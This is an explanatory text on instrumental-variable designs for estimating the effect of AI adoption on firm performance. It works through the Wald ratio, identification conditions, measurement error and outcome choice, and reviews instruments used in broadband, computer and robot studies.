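# Instrumental-variable designs for estimating the effect of AI adoption on firm performance

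## Why comparing AI adopters with other firms misleads, and what an instrument does

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a factor that changes whether people or firms take up some treatment and affects their results in no other way. Economists use instruments to estimate cause and effect where nobody has run an experiment. The idea goes back to the 1920s, when Philip Wright and his son Sewall wanted to estimate the slopes of supply and demand curves in farm markets but had only prices and quantities, which supply and demand determine together. Later economists used it to estimate the returns to schooling, the effect of military service on earnings and the effect of children on mothers' work. They now also use it to estimate how much adopting artificial intelligence (AI) changes a firm's performance.

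Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not can mislead, partly because large firms are more likely to adopt it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that put the share of US firms using AI in any business function at 19.8% in late April 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 35.3% in late March. Large firms also differ from small ones in many ways besides AI use.

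Economists have long expected that those who choose a treatment usually differed from the rest beforehand. In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) contrasts the farm trials that statisticians started with, where the researcher decides which plot gets which fertiliser, with the settings that economists study, where people and firms choose for themselves.

### What the plain comparison picks up

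The standard way to compare AI adopters with other firms is an ordinary least squares (OLS) regression of performance on adoption. Without other variables, the coefficient on adoption is the average performance of adopters minus that of non-adopters. That difference includes the effect of AI and the effects of any other differences between the two groups.

Firms that use AI also differ from other firms in ways that can affect productivity. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses a European Investment Bank survey from 2019 to 2024, in which 71% of AI users tracked their results against formal targets, compared with 46% of other firms. Among AI users, 49% had introduced a new product, process or service, compared with 37% of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that formal tracking alone raises the logarithm of output per worker by 0.10,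 or about 10%. The 25-point gap in tracking would then create a difference of 0.025 between the two groups even if AI had no effect. This kind of selection pushes the OLS estimate up. Researchers can control for what they have measured, and in this survey the productivity gap fell from 0.162 to 0.028 once they controlled for investment, profitability, debt and assets. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.028 a better measure of management would remove.

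Following the same firms over time does not solve the problem. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) traces employment back to 1978 at the establishments of US firms that reported using AI, robots and other technologies in 2016–2018, when AI meant predictive systems rather than language models. The adopters' establishments were larger and grew faster than others decades before AI spread, and the difference in growth did not widen afterwards. In a before-and-after comparison, growth that was already under way could look like an effect of AI. The study measures employment and lacks the year in which each firm adopted, so it is better evidence of which firms adopt than of what AI does.

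The same kind of firm has led the adoption of language models. In *How Organizations Use AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and academics under contract to the company, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the financial records of US public companies. The adopters were larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than the other listed firms.

Performance can also drive adoption, which economists call reverse causation. Among the large US companies that Yu and colleagues studied, those with deeper AI use had higher stock-market values relative to their assets, but the researchers point out that firms with better prospects may be more likely to adopt AI. If so, OLS again overstates the effect. They found no clear link between AI use and revenue per employee, and one explanation they offer is that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive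 staff may find AI more attractive. When struggling firms adopt AI to catch up, OLS understates the effect.

Errors in recording which firms use AI also distort the comparison. Angrist and Pischke's textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables in Action* gives the standard result that random error in the measured cause pulls the OLS coefficient towards zero. In AI data the error often comes from missed adopters. Chatterji and colleagues count a firm without a ChatGPT Enterprise account as a non-adopter even though it may use another company's model, and warn that this could shrink the measured differences. Suppose every recorded adopter really uses AI, but a fifth of the recorded non-adopters do too, for reasons unrelated to performance. The comparison group then gets a fifth of the effect, so OLS returns only 80% of the true effect.

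These errors can bias an OLS estimate upward or downward. A researcher cannot correct the estimate simply by lowering it, because the true effect may be larger.

### A fibre line as an instrument

Suppose, as an invented example, that a region lays a new fibre line through some of its districts, along a route that has nothing to do with the firms there. In the connected districts 40% of firms adopt AI; elsewhere 30% do. Average log productivity is 0.02 higher in the connected districts. The fibre line is the instrument. Its effect on adoption, 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, is the first stage, and its effect on performance, 0.02, is the reduced form. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the Wald ratio, which takes its name from the statistician Abraham Wald:

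0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20

Among every 100 firms, connected districts have 10 more adopters than the other districts, and the firms' log productivity adds up to 2 more (100 × 0.02). If the fibre line raised productivity only by leading those 10 firms to adopt AI, they gained 0.20 each on average, or about 22% more output per worker. The estimate of 0.20 is therefore the average gain from AI among firms that adopted because of the line. It is ten times the difference between the districts because only a tenth of the firms produced that difference.

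This calculation compares districts, including every firm in them, rather than adopters with non-adopters. Well-run firms that would have adopted anyway appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out.

The Vietnam-era draft lottery in the United States is the textbook example with real data. From 1970 the authorities drew lots by date of birth to decide which young men they could conscript. Angrist and Pischke report that among white men born in 1950, draft eligibility raised the chance of having served by 15.9 percentage points and lowered average earnings in 1981 by $436. Dividing the fall in earnings by the increase in service gives an average loss of about $2,741 that year for men who served because of the lottery.

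### The four conditions, and the firms the estimate describes

The Wald ratio measures an effect of AI only if four conditions hold. The first is relevance, which requires the instrument to change adoption. Researchers can check this with data, and they have tests for a weak instrument, whose first stage is so small that estimates are biased and the usual confidence intervals are wrong. The second is independence, which requires the instrument to be as good as randomly assigned, given the controls. It would fail if the telecoms company had started with the districts where business was already booming.

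The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects performance only through AI adoption. The invented example is a poor one here, because a fast connection also helps firms sell online, hold video calls and move their files to the cloud. Assigning an instrument at random does not guarantee that the restriction holds. The draft lottery was random, so it satisfied independence, but *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by the economists David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, points out that some eligible men might have left the country to avoid the draft, and their absence could have affected their later earnings.

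The last condition, monotonicity, requires that the instrument push no firm away from adoption while pushing others towards it. It matters because the effect of AI differs from firm to firm. Under monotonicity, every firm belongs to one of three groups. Always-takers adopt with or without the fibre line, never-takers adopt in neither case, and compliers adopt only if they have the line. In the example, 30% of firms adopt in districts where no firm has the line, and these are the always-takers. In the connected districts, 60% still do not adopt, and these are the never-takers. The remaining 10% are compliers.

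Under the exclusion restriction, the line does not affect the performance of always-takers or never-takers, so they add zero to the reduced form. The reduced form therefore equals the share of compliers multiplied by their average gain from AI, and dividing it by that share gives the average gain. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this average gain the local average treatment effect.

The Wald ratio no longer gives the average effect for compliers if the instrument leads some firms not to adopt AI. For example, a firm might use the new line to send its bookkeeping to a contractor abroad instead of automating it with AI. Suppose that 15% of firms are compliers who gain 0.20 each from AI, while the line deters 5% who would have gained 0.60 each. The reduced form is 0.15 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 0. The first stage is still 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the Wald ratio is zero, although AI would have helped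 all these firms.

Even with a perfect instrument, the estimate of 0.20 gives no information about AI's effect on always-takers, which make up 30 of the 40 adopters among every hundred connected firms. These are likely to include the large, innovative firms that adopt first and dominate any OLS comparison. A researcher also cannot identify individual compliers, because a connected adopter may be either a complier or an always-taker.

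### When the instrument has an effect of its own

Suppose now that the exclusion restriction fails. Write β for the average effect of AI on compliers, π for the first stage and d for the direct effect of the fibre line on the average firm's performance. The reduced form then has two parts, πβ through AI and d by other routes. Dividing by π gives

estimate = β + d / π

The estimate equals the true effect plus d / π, where d is the instrument's direct effect on productivity and π is the first stage. Suppose that in the example faster file transfers and better calls raise log productivity by 0.01, about 1%. Then d / π = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10. This bias makes up half of the estimate of 0.20, so the true effect of AI is 0.10.

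Most people would find a direct effect of 1% plausible, but researchers could not detect it in most data sets. The instrumental-variable estimate divides by the first stage, so a small first stage magnifies the bias from even a small direct effect. The figures below illustrate this for a true effect of 0.10 and a direct effect of 0.01.

| First stage | Reduced form | Wald ratio | Share of the ratio due to the direct effect |
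|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 83% |

A failure of independence biases the estimate in the same way. If the connected districts had been 0.01 more productive before anyone laid the line, that 0.01 would take the place of d in the formula. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which replicated more than 60 published studies, makes the general point that weak instruments and violated assumptions make each other worse. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated instrumental-variable studies across 2,880 combinations of settings and found that larger samples did not remove the bias from a direct effect. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the biased estimate.

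The direct effect may fall only on always-takers, a case Jones (2015) worked out in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*. His example is a random subsidy for college tuition. Students who would have enrolled anyway also receive the money, which may change how much they later work. The ratio then equals the effect on compliers plus the product of the direct effect on always-takers and the number of always-takers per complier. In the fibre example there are three always-takers for each complier. If the line lets them run the AI they already had a little better, and each gains 0.02, the estimate is too high by 0.06.

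The bias can also be negative. Using published figures for American students, Jones put the direct effect of the subsidy at about −0.05 and the number of always-takers per complier at 2. Correcting for the resulting bias raised an estimated return to college from 0.22 to 0.32.

An instrument is not automatically better than OLS. If the true effect were 0.10, an OLS estimate of 0.13 would be closer to the truth than the fibre line's 0.20. Huang and McCartan (2025) argue in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* that a researcher who picks one method over another implicitly takes a view on how badly the other method's assumptions fail. Someone who prefers the instrument assumes that d / π is smaller than the selection bias left in the plain comparison. Statistics alone will not settle whether that is true, because it depends on facts about fibre lines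 and firms.

### Adding controls: two-stage least squares

Real districts are never quite alike. By accident of the route, the connected ones might contain more large firms, which adopt more and produce more per worker. Two-stage least squares extends the Wald ratio to this situation with two regressions:

1. Regress adoption on the instrument and the controls, such as firm size and sector, and use the result to predict adoption for each firm.
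2. Regress performance on predicted adoption and the same controls.

Among firms with the same controls, predicted adoption differs only by whether they have the fibre line, so the second regression uses only that variation in adoption. With a single instrument, the estimate is still the reduced form divided by the first stage, with both adjusted for the controls. If holding firm size constant cut the reduced form from 0.02 to 0.012 and the first stage from 0.10 to 0.08, the estimate would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. With several instruments, the method combines them into one prediction of adoption, so its estimate mixes the ratios from the separate instruments, and therefore the effects for different groups of compliers.

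Researchers let software run both steps together, because running the second regression by hand gives the right coefficient but the wrong standard error. They also have to choose controls carefully, because controls can remove the variation that the instrument provides. In data from a single year, a separate control for each district would leave nothing to estimate, since either every firm in a district has the line or none does. Controls that remove only some of the variation make the estimate less precise. Angrist and Pischke show this with a study that used men's quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling. Adding controls for exact age, which is closely tied to quarter of birth, raised the standard error of the estimated return to a year of school from 0.016 to 0.031.

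## Choosing the measure of AI adoption and the measure of performance

The first regression in two-stage least squares requires data on which firms use AI, and the second requires a measure of their performance. Recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that the datasets measure different things. Some identify firms that invent AI, while others identify firms that use it. Some capture in-house expertise, others capture services bought from outside, and some reflect investors' perceptions more than what firms do.

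The choice of adoption measure affects the first stage. A new AI degree at a nearby university may change whom a firm hires, while a cheaper chatbot changes what it buys. A researcher who measures adoption by counting the AI specialists on the payroll could find a strong first stage for the degree and none for the chatbot, even if both led firms to use more AI.

### What each record captures and misses

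Surveys usually measure AI adoption with a yes/no question, and the answer depends heavily on the wording. Until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November it began asking about use in any business function, and the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Many firms had been using AI in marketing or administration, which the old question left out. Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that firms can adopt AI without their workers using it.

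A single yes/no question about AI use can also combine different technologies. In *Who Adopts AI*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked Danish surveys to official registers and found that firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt machine learning and similar tools, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to adopt generative AI.

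Other researchers count AI-skilled staff. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) built the best-known such measure from resumes and job postings. It captures how much a firm invests in AI as well as whether it does, and it covers many years. But a firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for everyone and hires no specialists scores zero. Job postings also miss firms that already employ people with the right skills. Large employers dominate the count. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that almost 6% of firms had a posting that mentioned AI at the end of 2025, compared with half of the 1% of firms with the most postings.

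Software records give the date of adoption. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu used a commercial database of the IT products at each company site, which let them compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Their data on firms' patents end in 2021, so the study mostly concerns predictive AI. An installation record shows that a firm has a product, but reveals little about how much its staff use it.

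Spending data come closer to showing how much firms use AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used card payments and invoices from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. He counted payments to OpenAI and Anthropic but could not isolate spending on AI from Google, Meta or Microsoft, or see all the costs of running AI in-house. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by Ramp, puts adoption among Ramp customers at 46.6% in early 2026, though businesses that choose such a platform may be keener on new technology than most.

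Usage logs are the most detailed record of AI adoption. Chatterji and colleagues counted the tokens, or small pieces of text, that ChatGPT produced for each Enterprise customer. Their data leave out other companies' models, personal accounts, and software that connects directly to OpenAI's models.

The definition can matter just as much within one survey. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the Census Bureau on AI questions for its 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, before generative AI spread. The questions covered AI use in six business functions, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and the use of technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants reported some use of AI, but the share was 13% under the narrower definition from an earlier Census survey, which covered only technologies. Average intensity, roughly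 the share of a plant's activity that relied on AI, was about 8% on the broad measure and 2.3% on the narrow one.

McElheran and colleagues also counted plants that were only testing an AI technology as non-users of it. This would be a problem if an instrument mainly prompted trials, because the costs of those trials would appear in the reduced form but the trials would not count as adoption in the first stage.

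### Why undercounting inflates the estimate

An instrument can correct the bias caused by random error in a continuous measure. Suppose firms report the percentage of their work that involves AI, and some report too much and others too little, by amounts unrelated to their true use, their performance or the instrument. These errors bias the OLS estimate towards zero. In the fibre-line example, however, they average out within both the connected and the unconnected districts, so the difference in average use between the two groups is still correct. That difference is the first stage, so the errors do not bias the instrumental-variable estimate.

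Errors in a yes/no measure do not average out in this way. A survey can miss a true adopter but cannot overstate its adoption, and with a true non-adopter it can only err in the other direction. The error therefore depends on the truth. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, derived the effect on the estimate when the error has nothing to do with the instrument or with performance:

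estimate = true effect / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true adopters that the data record as adopters, and specificity is the share of true non-adopters that they record as non-adopters. In large samples, the instrumental-variable estimate is the true effect divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is too far from zero unless both equal 1.

In the fibre-line example, suppose a survey identifies only 60% of adopters, close to the ratio between the old and new Census figures, and never counts a non-adopter as an adopter. Measured adoption is then 24% instead of 40% in connected districts and 18% instead of 30% elsewhere, so the first stage falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The performance data don't change, so the reduced form stays at 0.02 and the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

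The same undercounting shrinks the OLS estimate. A researcher who finds an OLS estimate below the instrumental-variable estimate might therefore conclude that weaker firms choose AI, when undercounting alone could explain the gap.

A researcher who knows the detection rate can multiply the estimate by it to recover the true effect, here 0.33 × 0.60 = 0.20. Without the detection rate, the data give only a range for the effect. Jiang and Ding applied their method to a surgical trial with an estimated effect of 0.131. If the trial had errors of this kind in its records of which operation each patient received, the true effect could be between 0.074 and 0.131.

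Errors in measuring adoption that depend on the instrument can bias the estimate up or down. Suppose publicity around the fibre line makes connected firms more aware of the AI they already use, so the survey identifies 80% of adopters among connected firms and 60% among the rest. Measured adoption is then 32% and 18%, instead of the true 40% and 30%, and the estimate falls from 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.20, to 0.02 / 0.14, or about 0.14.

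### When the instrument deepens existing use

Even an accurate yes/no measure of adoption doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. Between June 2025 and March 2026, about half of the growth in the tokens that Chatterji and colleagues counted came from firms that had already adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. An instrument that makes AI cheaper or easier to use is likely to affect these firms too.

Suppose the fibre line leads 10 of every 100 connected firms to start using AI in one business function, and 15 of the 30 existing adopters to extend it from one function to two. If every added function raises log productivity by 0.08, the total gain is 25 × 0.08 = 2. The yes/no measure counts only the 10 new adopters, so the estimate is 2 / 10 = 0.20, which is two and a half times the true gain of 0.08 from adopting. The exclusion restriction fails for this measure because the line also raised the productivity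 of 15 firms whose recorded adoption status did not change.

The excess is the bias that Jones derived for a direct effect on always-takers. It equals the average gain of the deepening firms times their number per new adopter, here 0.08 × 15/10 = 0.12. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators*, show that this bias disappears if the instrument moves firms from no use to some use and leaves existing users as they were. This condition holds automatically when firms without the instrument cannot use the technology at all, which is rare now that anyone can open a chatbot. Rose and Shem-Tov note that researchers can look for violations by checking whether the instrument reduces the share of firms at any positive level of use. Here it reduces the share using AI in one function, because 10 firms enter that group and 15 leave it.

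Measuring the amount of use avoids this problem. If the treatment is the number of functions that use AI, the first stage is 0.25 functions per firm and the estimate is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. In general, the estimate is an average of the gains from each step up in use, weighted by how many firms the instrument pushes across that step. This average can still be misleading if the gains differ between steps. For example, if using AI in a first function loses money but adding a third is very profitable, the average may be positive even though firms that adopt AI in only one function lose money.

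McElheran and colleagues measure AI use with an index scaled in standard deviations, so their estimates give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. That effect is hard to translate into a decision a firm might make. If an instrument moves the index by only a tenth of a standard deviation on average, the reported effect is for a change ten times as large as the one the instrument produced.

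### Choosing the outcome

Suppose a firm has ten workers who cost $50,000 each, sells $2 million of goods a year, and spends $1.2 million on materials and services. It replaces two workers with an AI service that costs $60,000, and its sales stay the same. The change in its performance depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 0% |
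| Sales per worker | $200,000 | $250,000 | +25% |
| Value added per worker (sales minus purchases) | $80,000 | $92,500 | +16% |
| Profit | $300,000 | $340,000 | +13% |
| Sales per dollar of labour and purchases | 1.18 | 1.20 | +2% |

The last row is a simple version of total factor productivity that leaves out buildings and machinery. With the same first stage, an instrument would produce a different estimate for each row.

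Sales per worker does not subtract the cost of the AI service. This is a serious weakness because most adopters rent AI from outside providers, according to a survey of US executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Value added subtracts that cost. Total factor productivity also accounts for equipment, but it requires an estimate of each firm's capital. Researchers usually calculate it from revenue, so it can rise because a firm charges more. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and demand, and less from cost cutting. Executives also perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure, which is a reason to prefer accounting data to managers' estimates.

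Profit measures what the firm keeps, so it can stay flat if competition forces it to pass the gains on to customers. Market value reflects what investors expect. Acharya and colleagues found that, compared with non-adopters, firms had higher market value after adoption and about 8.87% higher total factor productivity, based on value added. The higher market value could partly reflect enthusiasm for AI, so it cannot replace a measure of output.

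### Controls that AI itself changes

Controls should measure differences between firms that existed before the instrument had any influence. Suppose AI raises log productivity by 0.10, and 0.04 of that comes from extra software that firms buy to make it work. Controlling for software spending leaves at best the other 0.06. It can also bring back some of the selection that the instrument had removed, because an unconnected firm that spends as much on software as a connected one, without the line to prompt it, may have been more ambitious from the start. Deuchert and Huber (2017), in *A Cautionary Tale About Control Variables in IV Estimation*, show that whether independence holds, given the controls, depends crucially on when firms or people acquire the characteristics that the controls measure.

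In McElheran and colleagues' manufacturing study, plants that used more AI had higher value added in OLS regressions with few controls. The relationship faded once the researchers controlled for size, industry and other characteristics. After they added the plants' capital, a rise of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Plants with more AI also had more equipment, so without the capital control the AI estimate would include the equipment's contribution. But the researchers also found that AI led plants to invest in robots, so controlling for capital may remove part of AI's effect. The same problem arises with management practices, which the researchers control for even though they attribute roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants to those plants abandoning practices that had worked.

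The usual solution is to measure controls before adoption. Pulito and colleagues took workforce characteristics from 2022 registers and adoption from surveys in 2023 and 2024. However, their index of digital maturity came from the same surveys as adoption, so it may already reflect adoption. Total factor productivity is an exception because its definition includes current capital. A researcher who wants to measure the whole gain per worker, including any from new equipment, should use value added per worker and leave current capital out of the controls.

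### Stating the time horizon

The effect of AI can change sign as firms adjust, so estimates made one year and five years after adoption could have opposite signs and both be correct. McElheran and colleagues found productivity losses in 2021, but between 2017 and 2021 labour productivity at younger plants grew about 2% more for each standard deviation of AI use. The growth figures cover only plants that survived, so they may overstate the gains. More recently, Babina and her co-authors studied US public companies from 2018 to 2024 and linked a rise of one standard deviation in AI investment to about one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, with gains that built up over several years.

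The dates also affect the first stage. Suppose the fibre line opens in 2023 and connected districts keep their 10-point lead in adoption for three years. In 2026 a cheap new product raises adoption to 60% in all districts. The first stage in 2026 data is then zero, although 10 in every 100 connected firms have three more years of experience with AI, which may make them more productive. Measuring adoption in years of use instead gives a first stage of 0.3 years per firm, and the estimate becomes the average gain per year of AI use.

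## How studies of broadband, computers and robots found instruments

Firms that bought broadband, computers or robots early differed in other ways from firms that waited, so economists needed instruments for these technologies. They used a public roll-out, a tax rule, the kinds of jobs in an industry and the spread of robots in other countries. None of these studies measures AI, but the same kinds of instruments are available for it and face the same objections.

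### Broadband: a staged public roll-out

In the late 1990s, Norway's parliament adopted a plan to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price. Because public funding was limited and mountains and fjords separate the towns, the state-owned telecoms company, Telenor, reached some municipalities years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses this timing as an instrument for firms' broadband adoption between 2001 and 2007.

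The study's instrument is the share of households in a municipality that could get broadband in a given year. The researchers had no data on availability to firms, but household availability can stand in for it as long as it shifts firms' adoption, and a poor stand-in would only weaken the first stage. The study controls for everything fixed about a municipality and everything common to a year, so it compares changes in places that got broadband sooner with changes in places that got it later.

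When broadband availability rose by 10 percentage points, another 2.3% of firms subscribed. The same rise increased output by about 0.4% for given inputs. Dividing 0.4 by 2.3 suggests a gain of roughly 17% for a firm that subscribed because of the roll-out. Akerman and colleagues do not report this ratio. It is crude because the output figure covers all joint-stock firms in their data, while the adoption figure covers only a survey sample.

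Akerman and colleagues estimated how broadband changed the contribution of each input to output. The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of it. According to the instrumental-variable estimates, adopting broadband raised the elasticity of graduate labour by 0.195 and lowered that of other labour by 0.133. The OLS figures were 0.091 and −0.030. The gap could come from selection or from unusually large effects among compliers, and the two explanations cannot be separated with these data. The model includes adoption and its products with capital, graduate labour and other labour, so it needs four instruments. These are broadband availability and its products with the same three inputs. The F-statistics, which measure the strength of each first stage, ranged from 28.6 to 56.7, well above the traditional rule of thumb of 10.

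The main objection to using the roll-out as an instrument is that it also connected households, so customers could start shopping online and staff could work from home whether or not their employer subscribed. Akerman and colleagues found no effect of availability on the share of firms that took orders online. But the standard error was 0.032, so the data are also consistent with a rise of about 6 percentage points when availability goes from zero to 100%, which is about a quarter of the 23-point first stage. They also found no sign that firms bought more computers when broadband arrived, and their results barely changed when they dropped telecoms and IT consultancy firms.

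One check uses always-takers, firms that had broadband where no household could get it, and never-takers, firms that had none where every household could. Under the exclusion restriction, availability should have no effect on either group. Among 2,233 such observations, the estimated effect on the elasticity of graduate labour was 0.009, against 0.076 among all firms. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.064, so the test rules out a direct effect as large as the full 0.076 but not one that accounts for most of it.

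Firms may also have hired more graduates because of broadband, in which case the study controlled for labour inputs that broadband itself had changed. When Akerman and colleagues fixed each firm's inputs at their 2001 values, the effect on graduate labour fell from 0.083 to 0.050 but remained statistically significant.

### Computers: a tax threshold

Gaggl and Wright, in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, cite a British study that used a geographic break in broadband availability and found that broadband had little effect on firm performance. Their own instrument is a tax rule that let small UK firms deduct the full cost of computers, software and communications equipment from their taxable profit in the year of purchase, between April 2000 and March 2004. A firm counted as small if it met two of three limits: 50 employees, £2.8 million in revenue and £1.4 million in assets. In practice,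 the number of employees decided most cases.

Gaggl and Wright compared firms just below the 50-employee limit for a tax break with firms just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should otherwise be similar. This would not hold if some firms had avoided hiring in order to qualify, but firms did not cluster just under the limit, and dropping those with 48 to 50 employees made little difference to the results.

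The first stage is the jump in spending at the threshold. Eligible firms invested about £71,000 a year more in software and £13,000 more in hardware. Their revenue per worker was about £11,400 higher, on an average of about £110,000, and their employees earned £23 more a week. Gaggl and Wright report these jumps side by side without dividing one by another. For a firm with 50 staff, the productivity figure amounts to £570,000 of extra revenue a year, or almost £7 for each extra pound of annual computer spending. If the firm were still using four years of purchases, the ratio would fall to about £1.70 of revenue a year per pound, which is still a lot for computers to produce without any other change in the firm.

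Eligible firms were also more likely to adopt advanced management techniques and to reorganise. If new software prompted the reorganisation, the resulting gains are part of the effect of computers. If firms instead spent the extra cash from the tax saving on improvements of every kind, the exclusion restriction fails. Gaggl and Wright reject the cash explanation because they find no jump in investment in other equipment at the threshold. However, their estimate of that jump has a standard error of £233,000, so the data are also consistent with a jump of £400,000, almost five times the jump in computer spending.

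The productivity gap disappeared once the allowance ended, although firms kept the software. Gaggl and Wright call this something of a mystery. Larger firms may have caught up, or small firms may have abandoned their changes. Eligible firms also seem to have brought forward purchases they had already planned. An instrument that changes only the timing of adoption identifies the effect of having a technology earlier than others, and that effect fades when the others get it.

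### Robots: which jobs a machine could do

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. One of their instruments is the share of an industry's working hours that robots could in principle replace. They calculated it from the jobs that Americans held in each industry in 1980, counting an occupation as replaceable if its title matched a task that robots later did, such as welding or painting. Industries could not have chosen their 1980 workforce in response to robots that had not yet spread.

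The weakness of this instrument is that it has one value per industry, the same in every country. A researcher cannot then control for whatever else is particular to an industry, because such a control would absorb the instrument completely. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in a paper also called *Robots at Work*, repeated the analysis with the original code. Its 14 industries include farming, construction and education, which used almost no robots and differ from manufacturing in their exposure to world competition and in much else. When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, the estimated effect halved:

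| | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| F-statistic of the first stage | 33.7 | 21.6 |
| Effect of robots on log output per hour | 1.21 | 0.61 |

The F-statistic for all industries is high, so the instrument would have passed a test of strength, but much of that strength came from the difference between factories and schools or farms.

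Graetz and Michaels's measure of adoption made the problem worse. They ranked industries by growth in robots per hour worked and used the rank, so the effects in the table are for a move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In an earlier version of the critique, *Robots at work*, the gap between the 5th percentile and the median is 0.087 robots per million hours and the gap between the median and the 95th percentile is 7.8, but the two gaps count equally in the ranking.

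Bekhtiar and colleagues still found that robots raised productivity. They estimated that output per hour would have been about 3.5% lower in 2007 without robots, compared with Graetz and Michaels's estimate of 5.1%. Bekhtiar and colleagues were more critical of another instrument from the original study, the share of an industry's tasks that involve reaching and handling. A higher share was associated with more robots across all industries but with fewer within manufacturing and mining, which they interpreted as a violation of monotonicity.

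Scores that rate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform are built the same way. An instrument made from them would separate office-based industries from the rest, and those industries differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

### Robots: adoption in other countries, and the shift-share formula

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied employment and wages in 722 local labour markets in the United States rather than the performance of firms. They used a shift-share instrument, which weights common shocks by each area's earlier exposure to them:

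z_c = Σ_i s_ci × g_i

Here s_ci is the share of area c's jobs that were in industry i in 1970, and g_i is the growth in robots per worker in industry i in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, adjusted for the industry's growth in output. The sum runs over 19 industries. The treatment is a similar sum built from American robot figures. Acemoglu and Restrepo instrumented the American figures with European ones because American industries may have bought robots for reasons that also affect jobs. Their example is a car industry that automates because its unions push up wages.

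Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two industries. European car makers added 8 robots per thousand workers and European food producers added 1. In one American town 40% of jobs are in cars and 60% in food; in another the split is 10% and 90%. The instrument is then

- car town: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8
- food town: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7

Suppose the car town gained 1.90 robots per thousand workers and the food town 0.85. The first-stage coefficient is (1.90 − 0.85) / (3.8 − 1.7) = 0.5. If the employment rate fell by 0.80 percentage points in the car town and 0.38 in the food town, the estimate is −0.42 / 1.05 = −0.4 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers.

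In this example the instrument equals 1 + 7 × the share of jobs in cars. The European robot figures only rescale the car share, so the design compares places that make cars with places that do not. If a slump in car exports had reduced employment in the car town by 0.2 points, the slump would account for almost half of the estimate.

To see when the formula works in general, write e_c for the part of area c's outcome that comes from causes other than robots, measured so that it averages zero across areas. The instrument is valid if z_c × e_c also averages zero. Substituting the formula for z_c and changing the order of the sums gives

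average of z_c × e_c = Σ_i g_i × a_i, where a_i is the average of s_ci × e_c

The number a_i is negative if areas with a lot of industry i did badly for other reasons. Either of two assumptions makes the sum zero.

One assumption is that the exposure shares are unrelated to other causes of growth, so that every a_i is zero. The growth figures can then take any values. In the example, car towns and food towns would have followed the same path without robots. A researcher who relies on this assumption has to find out which industries' shares affect the estimate most, often only a few, and defend those in particular. The evidence should show that areas with high shares had the same trends as other areas beforehand, and that the shares are not correlated with other predictors of growth, such as education. It also helps if using different industries' shares as separate instruments gives similar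 estimates.

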